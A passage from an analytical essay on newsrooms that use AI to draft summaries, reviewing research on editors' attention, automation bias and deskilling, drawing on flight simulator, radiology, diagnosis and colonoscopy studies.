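The editor will believe that errors are even rarer than that. An editor who catches only 27% of them, as the players did when searching for the rarest items, would find one about every six months. Each missed error looks like another accurate summary unless a reader complains, and few readers do, so missed errors add to the editor's trust.

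If comparing a summary with its source takes 15 minutes, finding one error takes an editor two and a half hours on average when one summary in ten is faulty. When one in a thousand is faulty, it takes 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. An editor who stops opening the sources is making the same calculation as Dell'Acqua's recruiters, and many managers would agree with it.

Yet readers may be better off, because in the formula for published errors a large improvement in the drafts can outweigh a large decline in the checking. The catch rates below come from two different search experiments, the one with tools and the airport game, and serve only as an illustration:

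| Per 10,000 summaries | One in ten faulty | One in a thousand faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share caught | 81% | 27% |
| Published errors | 190 | about 7 |

The share of errors the editor catches falls by two-thirds, but the number published falls by 96%. The editor hardly matters in the second case, because even if nobody read the summaries, the newsroom would publish ten errors, still far fewer than 190.

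A newsroom that misses 19% of errors in drafts with a 10% error rate publishes errors in 1.9% of its summaries. If a new model's error rate is below 1.9%, the newsroom will publish a smaller share of faulty summaries than before, even if its editors catch none of the errors. Above that rate, the result depends on how far the editors' attention drops. If the error rate halves to 5% and the share caught falls from 81% to 60%, the newsroom publishes errors in 2% of its summaries, slightly more than before. A modest improvement in the drafts is therefore riskier than a large one, because it can make editors less attentive without removing enough errors to compensate.

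The threshold is useful only if the newsroom knows its error rate, and an editor who finds one mistake every six months can't supply it. If the model gets worse after an update, or someone starts using it on court reports, that editor may take weeks to notice.

### From the cockpit to the page

A participant in the flight simulation had ten seconds to respond, while an editor can read a paragraph three times, open the source and call someone. Taking another 20 seconds to understand a doubtful sentence does little harm, so the findings about speed, including Endsley and Kiris's result on slow decisions, matter much less in a newsroom than in a cockpit. It is also doubtful that the half-hour limit applies to editors, because it comes from displays where almost nothing happens and because editors can take breaks.

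Having time to look again does not guarantee that people will look. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that medical images, unlike the fleeting signals in older attention experiments, stay in view until the reader moves on. People in the visual search experiments could also look for as long as they liked, yet they still missed the rare targets. Letting them correct their answers helped a great deal, but only because they had already seen the targets they failed to report. A delay before publication would therefore help an editor who realises just after approving a summary that a date was wrong, but it would not help an editor catch a false quotation that never aroused suspicion.

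Rereading the story would not have exposed the invented Poilievre remark because, unlike a T among Ls, the error was not visible on the page. The editor's attention therefore matters most earlier, when deciding whether to open the source.

The recruiters are the best guide to that decision, even though the evidence on their accuracy is weak. They were professionals reading documents at their own pace, and they had enough time. At 20 seconds each, 44 applications take about 15 minutes, and Dell'Acqua had hired them for an hour. People with the better AI could have looked harder without losing pay, and a bonus rewarded accuracy, but they spent no longer than people with no AI. The finding about competing tasks should also apply to editors, since few of them have only one task.

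Endsley and Kiris's explanation may apply to editorial work better than their measurements do. A person has to read the source to write a summary, but not to approve one. Anyone writing the *Berlingske* summary by hand would have noticed before starting that the article was missing.

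## Automation bias: why reviewers accept errors they could have caught

An editor can read a passage closely and still let an error stand because a machine wrote it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, divides these mistakes into two kinds. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow the machine's wrong output without checking it, or even though other evidence contradicts it.

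An editor using an AI tool to correct spelling makes an omission error by overlooking a misspelled surname that the tool failed to mark. If the tool changes a correct surname to a wrong one and the editor accepts the change with the right spelling at hand, the editor makes a commission error. Approving a false sentence in an AI draft when the source contradicts it is also a commission error. An AI summary that leaves out an important fact can lead to an omission error, which may be especially hard to avoid because, as *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, points out, the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

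Automation bias overlaps with the inattention that comes from monitoring. An inattentive editor doesn't take in the false sentence, while a biased one takes it in and believes it, or doubts it but defers to the AI. The published story looks the same in both cases, and even in a laboratory it can be hard to tell whether someone dismissed a reading that contradicted the automation or looked at it without taking it in.

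Fewer drafts or more breaks should help an inattentive editor, but they won't do much for one who trusts the AI more than themselves. Even undivided attention may not be enough. People in the flight simulation missed faults only when they had other work to do, but *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites studies that found automation bias in people with a single task. It also cites a study in which wrong prompts from cancer-detection software made readers miss cancers they had identified correctly without it.

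### Students with a fallible aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the standard experiment on automation bias in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight short flights in a simple simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes, but said the gauges and map were always accurate.

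Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the gauge or map that contradicted each one was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

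These students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the actual figure was 94%. They thought it was wrong almost one time in five and usually followed it anyway, so just telling editors how often an AI tool makes mistakes may not do much to stop them from accepting its errors.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds. In Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), Skitka compared this to people slacking off when they share a job. She also thought people treat a computer as an authority. Reporters who told each other that the desk would catch their mistakes shared responsibility in much the same way, although the desk usually read the story.

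As in the earlier flight simulation, the students had only ten seconds to respond to a gauge and nothing at stake beyond course credit. But the experiment isolates the effect of the aid, because both groups faced the same six unannounced events and only the group with the aid missed many of them.

### Whether expertise and training help

Newsroom managers tend to assume that journalists are harder to mislead than students in a simulator. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) describes four Norwegian newsrooms during the 2025 parliamentary election, all of which had trained their staff and required a person to approve AI content. The AI manager at the newspaper *Dagbladet* said that "source criticism should be part of the spinal cord" in journalism. The AI manager at the broadcaster TV 2 was confident that good journalists and editors would recognize faulty AI copy.

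In their 2010 research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

In one of the clearest demonstrations, reported by Aviation Today, professional pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, during which a warning display falsely indicated an engine fire. Researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine, yet later wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Some may have reasoned that a needless shutdown is less dangerous than a burning engine, but for an editor, it is usually safer to hold back a doubtful sentence than to accept it.

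Experience seems to reduce the problem. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
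|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a manager who looked only at those cases would see no reason to pay for experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as likely as the least experienced to get the right answer. Parasuraman and Manzey are right that experts are also susceptible to automation bias, but a newsroom that lays off its veterans may still lose the people best able to resist a wrong suggestion.

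Their conclusion about training may be a little too strong. In a second simulator experiment with 144 students, Skitka gave one group the usual instructions, which said they could check the aid's directions against the gauges and map. A second group learned that they must check every direction. A third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of each group saw "Verify" on the screen with every direction.

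Neither the order to check everything nor the word on the screen made a reliable difference. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by students given the usual instructions, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Most newsroom AI policies resemble the order to check everything, since they require a person to review all of it and may not describe the errors to look for.

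Showing reviewers the AI's reasons does not reliably prevent automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. An editor would therefore defer most readily on something like a quotation from an unrecorded interview, where the draft deserves the least trust.

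### Doctors given wrong advice by ChatGPT

The aid in Skitka's experiments gave short commands, whereas a language model can produce a fluent argument for its answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how doctors respond to such advice, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary medical references. Half of the doctors received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

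Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed advice. They listed the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group given the flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of flawed advice, because the second group also received sound advice on three cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group ranked the correct diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. Some of these doctors may never have seen the wrong advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

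The trial in Pakistan had no group working without AI, so it does not quite establish the researchers' conclusion that a language model's errors significantly degrade doctors' performance. Part of the gap between the groups could exist because the doctors given flawed advice did not get the correct advice that the others had. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment that did compare 223 health professionals with their own baseline. Correct AI advice made them far more accurate than they were alone, and incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate. The flawed advice in Pakistan therefore probably did some harm.

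Every doctor in the trial had taken the 20-hour course. The results show that this training did not make them immune to automation bias, but an untrained group might have done worse. The model's age matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and were measuring the doctors' performance.

Doctors who check AI-drafted replies to patients are a closer parallel to editors, because they can rewrite a draft before sending it. In a 2025 study summarised by PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, some drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and doctors missed two-thirds of these faulty drafts on average. epocrates, a medical reference service, adds that between 13 and 15 participants failed to deal properly with the errors, so the problem was not limited to a few careless people.

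If editors did as badly, a newsroom would catch about a third of the errors in its AI drafts. But reviewers sometimes do far better. According to *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a drop of almost nine-tenths. Much of the difference may be because speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in the sentence, whereas a language model's mistakes usually read well.

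Doctors may also be more independent at work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a trial in real clinics, where researchers tested whether notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment could be told apart from notes written without one. A classification program could hardly distinguish them, which the researchers took as strong evidence that the doctors were not copying. The result suggests that doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but the analysis did not measure how often the chatbot was wrong or whether the doctors noticed its errors.

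### The student newsroom

The study most relevant to editors, *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025), followed five student journalists in a university newsroom for 14 weeks as they turned its web articles into short TikTok videos. A faculty member acted as their editor.

The students used ReelFramer, a tool built on GPT-4. A student entered an article and chose a format, such as a dialogue or a comic analogy. The tool suggested characters, a plot and the facts to include, then wrote a script. The student could accept, edit or regenerate each part before performing the script on camera. In a weekly meeting, the editor reviewed the videos, asked for changes and decided which to publish. The students made 26 videos, mostly with the tool, and the editor published 16, which drew more than 500,000 views.

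The editor recorded each error in the first version of each video and whether the AI or the journalist had introduced it. A major error meant reshooting the whole video, and a minor one meant reshooting part of it. The researchers later repeated the exercise for four weeks with two professional television journalists, who made three videos each.

| | Introduced by AI | Introduced by the journalist |
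|---|---|---|
| Students, major errors | 11 | 4 |
| Students, minor errors | 15 | 4 |
| Professionals, major errors | 4 | 2 |
| Professionals, minor errors | 5 | 3 |

The journalists had accepted and filmed every AI error in the table. They had spoken the lines aloud, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. One script attributed information with the phrase "a little bird told me", which is poor sourcing for a news story. When the editor asked students why they had kept such phrases, they typically answered, "I guess it seemed OK." When a professional performed a line about "training my own railings", the editor wondered whether it was a local expression. The journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

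The editor who caught these errors had not used the tool to make the script and watched the finished video much as a viewer would. Copy editors traditionally have the same distance from a story. The journalists who made the script reported rewriting about half of the text, but they had started from the AI's version and had to decide what to change. A newsroom that removes its editors and asks journalists to check the AI text they have produced is left with only the reviewers who missed these errors.

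This seems to conflict with Skitka's second experiment, in which half of the flights had a co-pilot and two people made as many errors as one. But the co-pilot watched the same screen at the same time, received the same directions from the aid and also had arithmetic problems to solve, while the editor saw the work later and had the job of judging it. A second reader is probably more useful judging the finished story independently than watching the AI work alongside the first reader.

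Wang and colleagues studied seven journalists, far too few to estimate how often journalists in general accept AI errors. The editor was also one of the researchers and decided what counted as an error, so the table omits any she missed, and her success rate is unknown. She may have done better than the students because of her distance from the scripts, but her greater experience could also explain it. She may also have known what errors ReelFramer tends to make, since several of the researchers had helped to build it.

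The high proportion of AI errors is less striking given that the students used the tool for 20 of the 26 videos and that it wrote the first draft of most scripts. One student made three videos without the tool, but all of them contained too little information to publish.

Most of the errors concerned tone, length or wording. The most common major fault was a script so cheerful that the video resembled an advertisement. A few scripts had missing or unclear facts, but none of the researchers' categories covers invented quotations or false figures. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one would probably write fewer phrases like the one about railings.

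Wang and colleagues think the journalists deferred partly because they were new to this kind of video and saw the AI as the expert. They might well be more willing to overrule it on a council report. But any trained journalist should notice promotional language or a missing source, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. The students also rejected the AI's worst ideas without help. When it proposed that they play pregnant Black women in a video about birth services, they decided they couldn't do it respectfully and wrote different characters.

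The deference faded with feedback. Two of the five students finished the study with a video that needed no changes, and both professionals reached that standard with their third video. They had the necessary judgement and began to use it once the editor pointed out what was wrong, which fits unused capacity better than lost capacity. It also means the editor was improving the drafts as well as catching their errors.

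### When it pays to defer

Following a system that is usually right can be sensible, even though people who do so will be wrong whenever it is. On this view, researchers who plant errors and count how many people accept them are measuring the downside of a good policy and leaving out its benefits.

Skitka's first experiment supports the objection. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong or failed to announce. At these rates, the aid would have done more harm than good only if it failed on more than about a fifth of events. This estimate is rough because the researchers counted any response to an unannounced event, right or wrong, as noticing it.

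However, the objection is a better defense of omission errors than of commission errors. Watching every gauge takes effort, and a student who relied on the aid to announce events could spend that effort on steering, although the students' steering did not improve. Following a wrong instruction is harder to defend, because the students knew that the gauges were always right. They could have avoided the harm and kept nearly all of the aid's benefits by glancing at the gauge before they pressed the button.

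An editor's choice can be worked out in a similar way. Suppose an AI tool and an editor disagree about 100 details over a month. For each detail one of them is right, and the editor can accept the AI's version, keep their own or open the source, which settles 95 of the 100 correctly. The numbers are invented:

| Editor's policy | Errors if the AI is right in 80 | Errors if the AI is right in 30 |
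|---|---|---|
| Always accept the AI's version | 20 | 70 |
| Always keep the editor's version | 80 | 30 |
| Open the source | 5 | 5 |

Deferring to the AI reduces total errors when the AI is right in most of its disagreements with the editor. Its overall accuracy is a poor guide to this, because the two agree on most details. A tool could be right 98% of the time and still be wrong in most of its disagreements with a good editor. Deferring to the same tool might reduce errors in the spelling of foreign place names but add errors about what a councillor meant, so the editor has to know which kind of question it is.

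Opening the source works better than either policy, and automation bias in a newsroom mostly means not opening it when that would be easy. If there is no source to open, accepting the AI's version may be the best guess available, but a newsroom can also leave the detail out. Because opening sources takes time, some of what looks like bias may be the same judgment the recruiters made about how much effort to spend.

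Editors can also make the opposite mistake and reject good machine output. The recruiters overruled a lot of sound advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. Those doctors apparently deferred to it too little. According to an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, reported by Medical Economics, AI alone outperforms people and AI together where it is consistently better than people alone.

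In a newsroom, an editor would make this mistake by rewriting an accurate sentence or dismissing an AI checker's warning about a real error. Telling editors that AI cannot be trusted could make both more common. Whether the *JAMA* argument applies to editing depends on the task. It probably does for arithmetic and spelling, but in the student newsroom the human editor plainly improved on what the AI and the journalists had produced.

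It is also uncertain how much of the bias is specific to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. Editors may likewise believe a colleague's false sentence as readily as a chatbot's. At Ars Technica, for example, a co-author trusted the reporter's false quotations. If so, replacing reporters' drafts with AI drafts would not make editors more gullible, and the damage would come mainly from removing the second person who reads the story with fresh eyes.

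## Deskilling: whether practised editors lose the skill

The student journalists who used ReelFramer had the judgement to reject the AI's errors but didn't apply that judgement. An editor who had lost it would miss the same errors even when alert, suspicious and unhurried. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the gradual loss of a skill a person once had, because AI has done the work for a long time. Each decision to let the AI handle a task may be sensible, but together those decisions remove the practice that maintained the skill.

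According to the paper, deskilling is easy to detect because a new assessment will show a drop from an earlier one, but this only works if someone made the earlier assessment. Hospitals record how often doctors find growths, but newsrooms rarely know what share of errors their editors caught before AI arrived. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other professions, and how far it applies to editors depends on which skill they might lose.

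### Four skills an editor could lose

Checking AI drafts gives an editor practice in some skills and not in others. The last column is an estimate based on what the work involves:

| Skill | Example | Practice from checking AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a clean sentence | Making it clear who accused whom | Little, if the AI's prose needs few changes |
| Spotting an implausible figure | Doubting that Netflix shares fell 71% in a good year | Some, if the editor reads closely |
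| Knowing the beat | Remembering that the Boise brewery decided to stay open | Less than before, if the editor reads summaries instead of documents |
| Tracing a claim to its source | Looking for Poilievre's remark in the speech | A lot if the editor opens the sources, none otherwise |

Losing writing skill would do the least harm to error-catching. An editor who writes more slowly after two years of AI drafts can still see that a total is wrong. Tracing claims to their sources matters most for catching a language model's plausible inventions, and it also depends most on habit. An editor who looks up every quotation in an AI draft may get more practice at tracing than they got from reporters' copy, but one who only reads the drafts gets none.

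Knowledge of a beat can also go out of date even if the editor forgets nothing. An editor may remember who chaired the planning committee two years ago but be wrong about who chairs it now.

### What airline pilots kept and lost

Pilots offer a good test of whether some skills last longer than others, because they now supervise automation that does much of their former work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours.

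In one part of the test, the pilots followed a route from the flight computer, sometimes with the autopilot and sometimes by hand. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells them how to steer switched off. They still flew well without either aid. While approaching the airport area this way, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 5 of 48 attempts, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, and the difference was not statistically significant.

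In another part, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, which none of them had practised recently. All but one could still tune in a beacon. But in 5 of 32 attempts they strayed from the assigned altitude, by almost 4,700 feet on average. When they hand-flew the computer's route, their altitude errors averaged less than 1,000 feet. A pilot that far off can probably still hold an aircraft level but has lost track of what to do next. The researchers also disabled the cockpit's failure warnings without telling the pilots and made some instruments give false readings. Overall, the pilots had more frequent and more serious trouble keeping track of their position, deciding on the next step and recognising failures than handling the aircraft.

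Pilots' performance on these thinking tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was on. They reported thoughts unrelated to the flight about 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when flying by hand without the steering display. Airlines expect crews to follow the computer's work actively, for example by roughly calculating for themselves where to begin the descent. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who do this may keep their thinking skills. An editor could similarly work out a percentage from the source before looking at the one in the AI's draft.

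Casner's team did not test the pilots before they began using automation, so some of them may never have been good at beacon navigation, although all 16 said they had trained in it extensively. The paper describes an older experiment that did test people twice. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots had kept their handling skills, but their thinking skills had deteriorated significantly.

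Editing relies almost entirely on thinking skills. Noticing that a building has two different prices in the same story is more like tracking a plane's position without a map than like holding its altitude, so more of an editor's skill than a pilot's may be at risk. But an editor who checks AI copy still works with stories every day, unlike the pilots who stopped flying for four months.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

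The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI itself comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI after they had become used to working with it.

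The centres introduced the AI in late 2021. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction so that doctors could get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
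|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Doctor found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Examinations that found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, and allowing for chance, the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4% is observational, as the paper's subtitle says, because it compares different patients at different times. It is easily mistaken for a randomised result because the study took place inside a randomised trial. That trial randomised only whether the AI was on or off once a centre had it, according to the date of the examination. In that period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it. A randomised test of deskilling would have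 to give AI to some doctors and withhold it from others.

### Other explanations for the fall

The detection rate is the share of all patients in whom doctors found an adenoma. Nobody knows how many patients had one, so the rate doesn't show what share of adenomas doctors caught. It can fall because doctors get worse or because fewer patients have adenomas, just as an editor corrects fewer errors per 100 drafts if the editor gets worse or the drafts get better. Suppose doctors found an adenoma in three-quarters of the patients who had one, both before and after AI. The detection rate would still have fallen from 28.4% to 22.4% if the share of patients with adenomas had dropped from about 38% to about 30%.

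The later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, which would lower the detection rate, but the proportion of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. But the researchers could not adjust fully for the reason for the examination, which was missing from the records of more than a third of the patients. Poland had also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. Those people may have been less likely to have adenomas than the earlier patients.

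Science Media Centre Spain quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, who suggested that the doctors might have been overworked. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. But these figures leave out the screening examinations that had just stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less.

In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) review the published criticism, including the objection that the secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weak for the number of adenomas per examination, which fell by 20%, almost exactly in proportion to the detection rate, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas is a better reason for doubt, because it held steady,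 which suggests that even if the doctors were missing more growths, they were not missing more of the dangerous ones. However, they found only about 90 advanced adenomas across the two periods, too few to reveal a moderate decline.

The centres that had found the most adenomas before AI tended to show the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which a more ordinary period follows an unusually good one. Individual doctors showed a similar pattern. The five women began at 37.5% and the 14 men at 25.2%, and both groups ended at 22.4%.

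Doctors inspect the bowel mainly while withdrawing the camera, and the study has no record of how long they took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that this time could significantly affect detection. Without a record of it, it is unclear whether the doctors had lost any skill. If they spent less time looking, they still had the skill but were not using it, and a reminder might have restored their detection rate. The case for lost skill would be much stronger if they looked for just as long and saw less.

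Budzyń's team leans towards the first explanation without quite saying so. They suppose that people who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They also argue that the fall is unlikely to be due to the passage of time, because such experienced doctors' skills would hardly change within a few months. By the same reasoning, three months of part-time AI use is unlikely to have destroyed those skills.

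van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, proposed that doctors may shift their effort to other parts of the examination when a tool reliably handles one part. They consider this harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a way to generate hypotheses, not a definitive answer. That seems right. The study justifies looking for deskilling in other places, but it does not establish that deskilling occurred in Poland.

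### Colonoscopy studies that found no loss

A larger Norwegian trial has since looked for the same effect and not found it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 millimetres or more.

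| Share of examinations with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The results don't rule out a fall of up to about five percentage points among the experienced doctors. They also would not have shown a decline in spotting very small growths. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have depended on it.

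Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study. Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If so, the effect wears off, which would again suggest that the doctors still had the skill but weren't using it.

A Japanese study complicates that explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years at a centre with AI in half of its examination rooms, so they kept moving between AI and unaided work, as in Poland. The study included 53 doctors, according to a 2026 author commentary. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI continued to improve in the rooms without it, and the others stayed about the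 same.

The Japanese study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so gains from ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill. If three more years of practice had raised a doctor's detection rate by five points and AI use had lowered it by two, the researchers would have seen a gain of three. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team accepts that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and methods to allow a firm conclusion.

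The Polish result is nevertheless much better known. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review published in October 2026, cited that study as its only direct evidence on deskilling, although the Japanese and Norwegian results had appeared before the review's literature search ended. Someone who relied on the review would think the evidence is more one-sided than it is.

### Reading and checking claims after AI help

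Experiments with text are closer to editing than the visual task of finding a growth on a screen. Liu, Christian and Dumbalska (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included reading comprehension and mathematical reasoning. AI help improved people's results while they had it, but when they then worked alone, they did significantly worse and were more likely to give up.

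These trials do not show deskilling, because people do not forget how to read after briefly using AI. Liu and colleagues think AI leads people to expect immediate answers. An editor looking for one remark in a three-hour council meeting needs the persistence that people in the trials seemed to lose. If the impatience lasted, the editor would trace fewer claims, and the lack of practice might eventually weaken the skill.

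*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study by Rani and colleagues that tracked how well people verified claims over several weeks. AI improved their accuracy while they used it. Their accuracy on new claims immediately after using it declined from week to week, and their accuracy before using it did not detectably improve. The study had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout, so boredom or harder claims might also explain the decline.

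Some research that reports deskilling measures something other than skill. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and inferred a loss of skill partly from their confidence in solving problems and checking AI's answers. Confidence can fall because people have become worse at a task or because they have discovered how hard it is. An editor who learns how convincing an invented quotation can be should feel less confident.

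### Calculators, satnavs and other earlier tools

Past predictions that a new tool would weaken the mind have often been wrong. Plato worried that writing would harm memory, yet few people today think literacy has made anyone less intelligent. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They also cite a review of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used everyday technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment.

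This record is a good reason to doubt that AI makes people generally less capable, but it is less reassuring about editors. The finding on older adults concerns broad cognitive health, and people whose minds are already declining may use less technology. The calculator studies are more relevant because they tested particular skills. But a calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, so someone who forgets long division loses little by relying on it. A newsroom keeps editors because its AI makes mistakes. If using the AI weakened the editors' ability to find those mistakes, the newsroom would lose a skill it still needed.

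Satellite navigation is a less comforting precedent. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which habitual users had worse spatial memory, which also declined faster over three years. Finding one's own way is fairly similar to knowing a beat, since both depend on learning a place by moving around in it. But the research is observational, and people with a poor sense of direction may use satnavs more.

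Margondai and colleagues also consider why generative AI might break with the pattern. Earlier tools mostly stored information or did calculations, while people still composed the argument. Generative AI can also compose the argument. They call this a hypothesis with limited early support.

### Whether editing would fade faster or slower

None of this research tested editors, and neither Russell's nor Wang's team compared the same editors' unaided skill before and after their newsroom adopted AI. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Twenty editors could each read drafts containing 20 seeded errors before adoption and a different but equally difficult set a year later, both times without AI. With 400 opportunities to catch an error on each occasion, a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70% would probably be distinguishable from chance. Running the same test in a newsroom that had not adopted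 AI would help show whether AI caused the fall.

Even without such a test, there is reason to expect editing skills to fade faster than those of doctors and pilots, because editors get little feedback. A laboratory test can show a doctor whether a growth was an adenoma, and a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can see it on the instruments. An editor usually learns of a missed error only if someone complains, and few people do. But editors lacked feedback before AI too, so this may better explain why a newsroom would be late to notice a decline than why the decline would happen.

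Editors are also not required to practise, as pilots are, so an editor can work for years without tracing a quotation. According to Casner and colleagues, American pilots who have been inactive for six months are not allowed to fly by instruments alone, because those skills fade sooner than basic handling.

The main reason to expect a slower decline is that checking drafts is itself practice. Copy editors learned to check by reading other people's drafts, and an editor who reads AI drafts closely and opens the sources does much the same job. Judging by Russell's audit, most editors also still handle plenty of human copy.

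The Polish study may count against this argument. After AI arrived, the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it, and they moved the camera and searched the bowel themselves in every examination. If they lost skill despite so much unaided practice, editing some human copy might not protect an editor either. But something else seems at least as likely to have caused the fall, and in that case the study is no evidence that regular practice fails to protect skill.

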